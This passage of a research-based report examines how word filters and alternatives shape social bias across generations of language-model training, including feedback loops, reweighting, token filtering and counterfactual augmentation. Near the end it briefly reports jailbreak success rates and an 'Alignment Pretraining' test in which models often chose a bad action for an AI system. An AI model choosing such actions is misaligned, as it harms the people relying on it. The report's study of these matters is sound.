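Here r is the level at which the model settles, and s is the fraction of the distance to r that remains after each generation. Suppose r is 20%, s is 0.5, and 60% of the initial data is stereotyped. As before, the filter catches 60% of stereotyped text and deletes 10% of valid text. The table shows the stereotyped share in each generation after any filtering.

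| Generation | No filter | Filter the starting data only | Filter every generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 16% |
| 2 | 30% | 25% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 25% | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 21.3% | 20.6% | 6.4% |
| Long run | 20% | 20% | 6.3% |

Filtering once makes a difference of 20 points at first, but this halves with each generation and is 2.5 points by the third. In general, the difference after t generations is sᵗ times the original. By contrast, filtering every generation moves the resting point from 20% to 6.3%, and the data will end up there whatever its initial level. If the developer stopped filtering, the share would climb back to 20%.

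A developer who compares only the data's initial and final bias could easily misjudge a filter. When bias starts at 10%, it drops to 4.7% after one filtering but climbs to 18% by the third generation, so the filter appears to have failed. When bias starts at 60%, it ends at 22.5%, so the filter appears to have worked very well. Without any filter, the two datasets would have ended at 19% and 25%, so most of the apparent difference in the filter's effect comes from the model.

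There is some evidence for such a pull when a model's weights stay fixed. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, repeatedly prompted GPT-4 with data based on its previous answer. In one task, they gave it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each.

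The method relies on a result from the study of human learning. If each learner combines the data it sees with the same prior (its expectations before seeing any data) and then produces data for the next learner, the chain eventually reflects only the prior. GPT-4's answers settled after an estimated 1 to 11 rounds, depending on the task.

But in a coin-flip task, where the chains started with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, most ended near 0% or 100% rather than settling at one value. If gender bias behaved like this, the average over many chains could look moderate even though nearly every chain had become extreme. Zhu and Griffiths did not test social bias, so the fixed level in the illustration remains an assumption.

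A theoretical paper supports the idea that repeated filtering changes where a system eventually settles. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, Nasraoui and Shafto (2016) analysed systems that choose what people see and then learn from their responses. They concluded that the long-run result is a mixture of the learner's prior and the filter's bias. However, their filter changes as the system learns, while a word list changes only when someone edits it.

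### Retraining changes the model as well

Kattamuri and colleagues prompted a fixed model, so only the text could change. When a developer retrains a model on its own output, the model changes too, and the data may no longer have a fixed level of bias to return to.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022) show in *Data Feedback Loops* that when a model's outputs are added to its training data, whether bias grows depends on how the model chooses its answers. Suppose people have labelled two thirds of a set of photos of female health workers "nurse" and the rest "doctor", and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the likelier label will call every new woman a nurse, so the share of nurses rises when its labels go into the next training set. A model that picks at random, in the same proportions as its training data, keeps the share at two thirds.

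They also derive a limit on how far bias can grow. Say that people label m new examples in each round and the model labels k, and that the model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ. If this error doesn't increase as the dataset grows, then:

total growth in bias ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

If the model labels half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ. If it labels 80%, the limit is 5δ.

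In their experiments, a model that copied its data closely stayed stable. An image classifier trained on data in which half the pictures were dogs increased the share it labelled "dog" by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even when it labelled 80% of the new pictures. A model that labelled people in photos of activities such as cooking was much less stable. In activities where about 70% of the people in the data were labelled female, this model initially labelled 90% of people female. After 16 rounds, that share rose to 97% if the model labelled 80% of the new photos and 95% if it labelled half. In mostly male activities, the share it labelled male increased.

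If a model exaggerates whichever label is more common, a filter's effect depends on whether it changes which label is more common. For example, if 60% of the ambiguous photos are labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor", a filter that deletes 60% of the nurse photos and 10% of the doctor photos lowers the nurse share to 40%. A model that always picks the more common label then switches from calling everyone a nurse to calling everyone a doctor. If the nurse share starts at 90%, the same filter lowers it to 80%, and the model's answers don't change. With these deletion rates, the filter changes the answers only if the initial nurse share is between 50% and 69%. Taori and Hashimoto didn't test a filter, but this hypothetical example shows how a small difference in initial bias could matter a great deal.

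Language models can avoid this problem if they sample their words at random. Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2 on a growing dataset in which the model wrote 80% of the new sentence endings. With sampling, 14.5% of its output was toxic both at the start and after 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, the toxic share fell to 11.5%, but the text became more repetitive.

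The starting data can also determine which way a model drifts. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, had it write the same number of new ones, and trained the next model on those. They repeated this for ten rounds, and each model always produced its most probable continuation. When they started with equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, the share that a classifier labelled right-leaning rose from 53.7% to a peak of 67.6%. When they started with only centrist articles, the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, even though they mixed some of the original articles back in.

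Mixing in 10% real articles each round helped the model that began with balanced data, and its right-leaning share was 41.9% after ten rounds. So real text corrects a drift only if that text is balanced. The later articles in the unmixed run were largely incoherent, so their political labels are less reliable.

### Gender bias over five rounds of retraining

The closest evidence on gender comes from Proskurina and colleagues, who trained a model for five rounds on biographies it had either completed or written in full. They started with 27,752 human-written biographies, drawn in equal numbers from 28 occupations. When the model was completing a biography, they gave it the first 30 tokens, so it wrote only about half of the average text.

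They then had the model choose between a person's real occupation and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each occupation, they subtracted the share of women it classified correctly from the share of men. The overall gap is the square root of the average squared difference, so a few large differences count heavily.

They also varied which model they trained in each round. Some runs kept training the model from the previous round, while others started from the same original model each time, so that only the text carried over.

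| Training text | Model trained each round | Gap at start | Highest gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | Previous | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Completed biographies | Previous | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Completed biographies | Starting | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole new biographies | Previous | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Whole new biographies | Starting | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Repeated training also damaged the control model, which was trained on human text. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 42.1% to 34.6%, close to the 32.1% scored by the model that kept training on completed biographies. Yet its gender gap didn't grow, so the growth in the other runs probably came from the synthetic text. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that going back to the starting model partly limits the damage. That holds for completed biographies, but with whole new biographies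 the final gap was larger.

Every run began with the same biographies, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened with a different initial level of bias. It also didn't include a filter.

### What happens in the long run?

A mathematical study helps to explain when an early correction lasts. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, consider a developer who adds new real data and new synthetic data in each round, keeps everything, and retrains on the whole collection. If all the real data comes from the same biased source, they prove that the model ends up with that source's bias. If the real data becomes less biased over time, the model approaches the unbiased distribution. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor in one case, its error after t rounds is at most proportional to:

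t^(−min(p, q, α))

In this formula, α is the share of each round's new data that is real, p measures how quickly the model improves with more data, and q measures how quickly the bias in the real data declines. The smallest of the three determines the rate.

For a word filter, this implies that cleaning only the first batch has no lasting effect, because unfiltered batches eventually outweigh it. Filtering every batch of real text in the same way has a lasting effect, but the model then learns the filtered distribution, including any stereotypes the filter missed and any groups it nearly erased. The proof assumes that the model can learn any relevant distribution given enough data, so the model's own bias disappears in the long run.

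The error may take many rounds to shrink. If only 10% of the new data is real and α is the smallest of the three numbers, the upper limit on the error after 100 rounds is still 63% of what it was after the first. The proof also doesn't directly cover cross-entropy, the usual training objective for language models. A text experiment in the same paper, with a 125-million-parameter model, found that 10% real text was enough to preserve variety over 50 rounds, but it didn't measure social bias.

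Adding unbiased real data may not stop bias from growing over a few rounds. Li and colleagues studied biased synthetic text in hiring and salary advice. In each round, they mixed 3,600 unbiased real examples with biased synthetic ones. The gap between the salaries recommended for men and women still widened, and the model recommended fewer and fewer Arabic candidates. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the synthetic text was deliberately biased and the experiment was short.

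### Could it just be chance?

A filter that does nothing will often appear to help at some levels of initial bias and hurt at others. If chance alone decides whether a score rises or falls at each of three levels, there are eight equally likely patterns. Six of them include both rises and falls, so mixed results should appear 75% of the time.

A large synthetic dataset can contain little independent information. If 50 instructions produce 6,250 over three generations, each has 125 descendants, which probably resemble one another. In a dataset balanced between men and women, the standard error of the gap between their shares is about 1/√n, where n is the number of independent instructions. It would be 0.013 if all 6,250 were independent, but 0.14 if each family of 125 counted as only one independent instruction. The larger value is about the size of the increase in bias that Kattamuri and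 colleagues attributed to their filter at the middle level. The true standard error is probably between the two, and comparing runs that share starting instructions would remove some of the variation.

Chance can also distort a score that ignores the direction of a gap, because it can only push the score up from zero. In balanced data with n independent families, the score averages about 0.8/√n, which is 0.11 for 50 families. Randomly deleting 15% of the families would raise that average to 0.12, and deleting 40% would raise it to 0.15. More biased data usually loses more text to a filter, so its score could rise more for this reason alone. The effect is too small to double a score, but each initial level of bias still needs its own size-matched control.

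The biographies show how unstable such figures can be. There were two versions of the training: in one, later rounds continued with the new model, and in the other they went back to the starting one. According to the published description, the first round of training on completed biographies should be the same in both. Yet the overall gap was 15.8 in one version and 17.5 in the other. The model recognised female fashion models more often than male ones by 19 percentage points in one version, but recognised the men more often by 46 points in the other. Either the two versions differed in some undescribed way or chance had a large effect.

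Chance can also make gaps appear to move towards a fixed level. In the run that continued training on completed biographies, the gap grew in 17 of the 21 occupations where it started below 10 points, and in 3 of the 7 where it started above 10. The model may really have moved the gaps towards some middle value, but an unusually large gap is often partly due to luck, so it tends to shrink when measured again, and a gap near zero has little room to shrink, so any sizeable change will make it larger.

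The design in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) could separate these explanations, although the study was about grammar, not social bias. The researchers used two models with 7 billion parameters each. For each of ten generations, they trained a copy of the original model on text from the previous generation's model. They kept all the text, a random 70%, or the 70% that another model rated most useful for tasks such as answering questions, and ran each version with five random seeds.

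One study measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structures. Of the methods tested, including random deletion, only the quality filter preserved this consistency. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With artificially regular starting text, it began at 0.52, rose slightly, and ended at 0.33. The starting text made little difference by the end, and an experiment that stopped after three generations would have shown an improvement instead of a decline.

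## What can be done instead of deleting text by its words?

Adding balanced examples is the alternative to word filters with the most direct evidence of reducing social bias. Researchers have tested most of the others on toxicity, medical knowledge or images, and those results may not carry over to stereotypes.

| Method | What happens to the text | Likely effect on diversity | Tested mainly on |
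|---|---|---|---|
| Context-reading classifier | A model deletes text by its meaning | Loses less harmless text, but can still hit some groups harder | Toxicity |
| Token filtering | Training skips or hides single words | Keeps the rest of the page | Medical knowledge, toxicity |
| Reweighting | Surviving text about thinned-out groups counts for more | Restores proportions, but not the lost texts | Images |
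| Neutral rewriting | A model rewrites the text | Keeps the topics, in one model's style | Social bias, with weak results |
| Labelling | Harmful text stays, with a marker | Keeps everything | Safety |
| Balanced examples | Developers add or swap text | Adds text about neglected groups | Gender bias, in small models |

### Judging a page by its meaning

A model that reads the whole passage can in principle delete toxic pages and keep topical ones, which only discuss a harm. Mendu and colleagues built such a classifier, HarmFormer, which has 149 million parameters and reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page. They trained it on 253,000 pages that GPT-4o had labelled safe, topical or toxic.

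HarmFormer works well on sexual content, where it found 88% of the toxic pages and 92% of its detections were correct. On hate and violence, the category closest to social bias, it found 44% of the toxic pages and 59% of its detections were correct. Most of its false alarms were pages that reported a hateful statement without endorsing it, so a developer who used it to filter out racism would also lose some journalism about racism. These scores treat GPT-4o's labels as correct, but GPT-4o itself found only 61% of the toxic pages in this category when tested on pages labelled by hand.

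A developer could skip the small classifier and have a large model judge every page, but instructions written for one model may not work well with another. Mendu and colleagues tuned their instructions for GPT-4o, which found 79% of the toxic pages. With the same instructions, Gemini 2 Flash found 55%, Gemma 2 27B found 23%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. Newer models may do better, but the instructions need to be tested again each time the model changes.

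A classifier that reads words in context can also treat groups unequally. *How AI Fails* (2025), which presents an interactive tool for demonstrating dialect bias in toxicity classifiers, calls that bias well documented. A classifier therefore needs to be audited for how it treats each group, just as a word list does, and the audit is harder because nobody can read the classifier's rules.

### Hiding words instead of deleting pages

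A filter can also act on single tokens. If a 1,000-word history article quotes a slur five times, a page filter removes the whole article, while a token filter excludes only those five words from training.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried two ways to filter individual tokens. Loss masking lets the model read the flagged tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. They pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

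When both methods removed the same amount of medical knowledge, token filtering harmed the models' knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. It also became more effective as the models grew. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the largest token-filtered model on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the largest document-filtered one.

The method depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A classifier trained on labels for whole sentences was only slightly worse than one trained on labels for single tokens. This is encouraging for filtering stereotypes, since people can judge a sentence more easily than a word.

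These results concern medical knowledge, and Rathi and Radford give a reason to expect different results for bias. A model that has never trained on medical terms can recognise them as unfamiliar, but toxic text mostly consists of words that the model knows from harmless contexts. Stereotypes are even harder to detect, because a sentence like "The nurse hung up her coat" has no token that a classifier would flag.

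The closest test so far used toxic text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, took a one-billion-parameter model near the end of pretraining and replaced about 5% of its last four billion tokens with toxic Reddit threads. For an ordinary token to which the model gives probability p, the training loss is −log p, which rewards a higher p. For flagged tokens, they tried two replacements:

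masked loss = 0

unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p)

The masked loss doesn't train the model to produce the token, and the unlikelihood loss lowers the token's probability p. In both cases the token stays in the context when the model predicts the harmless words that follow, so the model still has to learn something about what the token means.

Both versions recognised toxic comments better than a model trained on the same threads in the ordinary way, and they wrote much less toxic text. A control trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve at recognition, so the toxic sentences seem to have mattered. However, the unlikelihood loss raised the model's perplexity on harmless Reddit text to 17.9, compared with 17.1 with masking, probably because it pushed the model away from the forum's style in general. If the same happened with a dialect, this loss would make the model worse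 at harmless text in that dialect.

Each method had three runs with different data orders and different toxic threads, which makes this evidence firmer than most. It still doesn't show how the methods would affect a stereotype. If a developer masked the loss on "her" in the sentence about the nurse, the model could still learn the same association from "She works as a nurse" by predicting the job from the pronoun.

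### Giving the remaining text more weight

Reweighting leaves the deletions in place and is meant to correct the imbalance they cause. In the best-known case, described in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, OpenAI used classifiers to remove sexual and violent pictures from an image generator's training data. To check the filter, it trained two earlier models with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced images of almost only men.

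Captions helped explain why, as OpenAI's filter had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers might also be biased. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule, because OpenAI preferred removing acceptable images to missing ones that broke the rules.

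OpenAI illustrates its remedy with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting each dog twice in training restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used its probabilities as a weight:

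weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. A very accurate classifier might learn the filter's rule, so OpenAI chose a weak one that picks up broad categories. With the weights, the changes in how often "man" and "woman" appeared shrank to about 1%, in opposite directions, and the model's pictures became more like those of the model trained on unfiltered data.

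Reweighting only undoes the bias that the filter added. The unfiltered model also drew mostly male chief executives, and reweighting is meant to reproduce that. It can't restore variety either. Suppose a blocklist leaves 2 of 20 texts about gay life in a corpus. Giving each a weight of 10 restores the topic's share, but the model still learns about gay life from only two texts. If one of them is hostile, half of what the model learns about the topic is hostile too.

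OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for its next image model, the company loosened its broad filters on sex and violence and added narrower ones for categories such as hateful imagery. It says these changes enlarged the dataset and reduced bias against generating women, but gives no figures. By default, the people in the model's pictures were still disproportionately white and young, and also female, so OpenAI had ChatGPT add more varied descriptions to users' prompts.

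### Rewriting the text or labelling it

Rewriting text in neutral language has done little to reduce bias so far. When Trhlik and colleagues had a model rewrite toxic sentences politely, bias barely fell. When Görge and colleagues fine-tuned a model on neutral wording, the engineers in the model's output were still mostly male.

A more ambitious kind of rewriting adds an explanation of what is wrong with the original. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to turn harmful web pages into 100 billion tokens of material such as lectures, podcasts and conversations. One page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The new text condemns what it describes, which the old caption did not, but its opening leaves out the town and year and says only that the picture is "from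 a long time ago". Rewriting on this scale keeps topics in the corpus but replaces many people's wording with one model's.

Maini and colleagues also kept some harmful text and inserted a marker into it. When the model generates text, a search procedure favors continuations that the marker is unlikely to follow, which steers the model away from harmful text. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this method, filtering, rewriting and examples of refusals together cut the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%. These rates measure safety, not stereotyping.

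Whether a model learns to write a "quarantine" marker or only sees it in training may matter a lot. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compared two versions of a 120-billion-parameter model trained with such a marker. One learned to predict the marker like any other token, while the other saw it but never learned to write it. The two behaved equally well at first. After further training on risky advice, the second version was markedly safer, and the researchers don't know why.

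Labelling preserves the most diversity because it deletes nothing. For social bias, though, someone has to decide which texts get the label. If a classifier mistook African American English for abuse, the model would learn directly from the labels to avoid the dialect.

### Adding balanced examples

Counterfactual augmentation has lowered gender bias in pretraining. In the Gemma experiment, gender swapping brought the downstream score close to zero, although that score may only compare the numbers of male and female instructions. But mechanical swaps can produce sentences that nobody would write, which helps explain why fine-tuning on them often makes a model's language worse.

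*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* tries to fix this in three steps. First, a program swaps the gendered words in news commentary. Llama 3 8B then rewrites each sentence with more context so that it reads naturally. Finally, Llama paraphrases each result several times, and the researchers use the smaller model they want to debias to measure how uncertain the meaning is, dropping the 30% of sentences that score as most uncertain. This last step also filters text, but by how clear its meaning is rather than by which words it contains.

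| Model | StereoSet (ideal 50%) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50%) | Language score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untouched | 60.0% | 58.0% | 79.9 |
| BERT, plain swapping | 58.6% | 55.0% | 68.4 |
| BERT, context-aware | 57.8% | 53.4% | 78.7 |
| GPT-2, untouched | 63.2% | 51.5% | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, plain swapping | 57.3% | 50.0% | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, context-aware | 56.1% | 50.8% | 75.3 |

Context-aware swapping mainly helps by preserving the model's language ability. BERT lost about one point with it, compared with more than 11 with plain swapping. The advantage in bias is small, since BERT's CrowS-Pairs scores are consistent with a test of 262 sentence pairs, and if the test was that size, the two methods differ by four pairs. On tasks such as predicting occupations from biographies, context-aware swapping mostly did no better than plain swapping.

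The study did not include a model fine-tuned on ordinary text as a control. When Görge and colleagues used that control, most of their gains disappeared. The study also had no model fine-tuned on sentences that Llama had rewritten without swapping, which would show how much the swap itself contributes. It covers only men and women, and its largest model has about one billion parameters.

### The case for filtering less

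Two studies from 2026 suggest that developers may gain less from filtering than they expect. Neither measured social bias.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, did best on the unfiltered sample. Even adding pages with their words in random order eventually helped. The researchers think a large model can keep bad text from interfering with good text, while a small one lacks the capacity to do so.

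For a 240-trillion-token collection of Common Crawl pages, the researchers project that the unfiltered version would outperform the filtered one only at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. Below that level, they still expect filtering to help.

Their argument may not extend to stereotypes. They measured how well models predict three collections of fairly clean text, including C4, which had already been filtered with a blocklist. They also expect lasting harm from fluent text that teaches a false connection, such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen". In a brief check of Common Crawl, they found far more pages supporting a correct answer than contradicting it, so a large model can learn the correct answer despite the errors. But most pages may repeat a stereotype. If most pages about nurses use "she", more text and more training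 will strengthen the association in the model.

*Alignment Pretraining* compared filtering with adding examples of good AI behavior. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI system. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI from the training text. They trained another on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, which made up about 1% of the total. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

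| Training text | Questions covered by the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered with a blocklist | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

The blocklist helped, but the good examples helped much more, and combining the two gave about the same result as the examples alone. The researchers replaced the deleted documents with repeats of the remaining ones, so the filtered model didn't train on less text. However, they ran each version only once because a run took about 20,000 GPU hours.

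The result fits the pattern in fine-tuning, where examples that contradict a stereotype change a model more than deletion does. But the researchers generated roughly 2,800 documents for each question in the first column. Covering every job, group and trait that people stereotype would take far more planning, and the model that generates the documents could introduce other stereotypes.

### The case for keeping a word list

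Filtering with a word list is fast and takes little computing power. OpenAI needed only a few minutes to count keywords in hundreds of millions of captions. Ngo and colleagues had to run a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the opening of every page in a 366 GB corpus, because models with 128 million and 355 million parameters could not do this reliably. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) likewise describes keyword rules and blocklists as an efficient way to exclude openly harmful content, alongside classifiers that judge the text itself.

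Anyone can also read a word list and correct it. Ngo and colleagues edited their list so that the filter would not delete mentions of identities such as "Asian" or "Canadian". Correcting a classifier this way requires collecting new examples, retraining it and checking that it hasn't become worse in other ways.

These strengths make the list suitable for a first pass, where it only selects pages to run through a classifier. For C4, the classifier would have had to process only about a fifth of the text.

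Suppose a word list flags 24 of a corpus's 30 toxic pages and 44 harmless ones. A classifier then checks the 68 flagged pages and correctly labels 80% of the toxic ones and 80% of the harmless ones. The developer deletes only the pages labeled toxic, which removes about 19 toxic pages and 9 harmless ones, instead of 24 and 44. Harmless pages fall from 65% of the deletions to 31%, but the share of toxic pages caught also falls, from 80% to 64%. The classifier can prevent false removals, but it cannot catch the 6 toxic pages that the list missed because it checks only flagged pages.

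### How to test a filter

A developer can test any of these filters in the same way, whether it uses words, a classifier or both.

1. Count what the filter removes. Compare the number of texts that mention each group, before and after, and do the same for dialects and topics as far as software can recognise them. This is cheap enough to repeat whenever the list changes.

2. Read a random sample of the deletions for each group. If 30% of a group's deleted texts are harmless, a sample of 50 gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points and a sample of 200 about 6. At least two people should judge each text, including speakers of the dialect in question, and they should read a sample of the kept texts too, to estimate how much biased text the filter misses.

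3. Build two controls. One deletes the same amount of text at random, counted in tokens, because a word filter tends to hit long pages. The other control deletes harmless text about the same groups, to show whether a lower bias score just means that the model has learned less about them.

4. Prepare the data at several initial bias levels, such as 10%, 30% and 60% stereotyped examples. Keep the size of the dataset and the ratio of men to women the same at every level. Otherwise a change in the score could come from those instead.

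5. Train each version several times, with a new random seed and a new random deletion each time. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and k is the number of runs per version, the smallest difference between two versions that chance is unlikely to explain is roughly:

   1.96 × σ × √(2/k)

The threshold is 2.77σ for single runs and 1.39σ for four runs. To show that the filter works better at one bias level than at another, the developer has to compare two differences, which raises the four-run threshold to 1.96σ. The real thresholds are somewhat higher because σ is an estimate.

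6. Measure what the finished model does on its intended task, using items that share no word list with the filter. Report error rates for each group, the direction of any gap and overall accuracy, so that a damaged model can't pass for a fair one.

With three bias levels, four versions of the data (unfiltered, filtered and the two controls) and four runs of each, the plan needs 48 models. If each takes the 30 GPU hours that Trhlik and colleagues needed for their small model, the total is 1,440 GPU hours, about three times the compute needed to pretrain BERT once. A developer can then repeat the most important comparison on a larger model, and should keep the filter only if it beats both controls there too.
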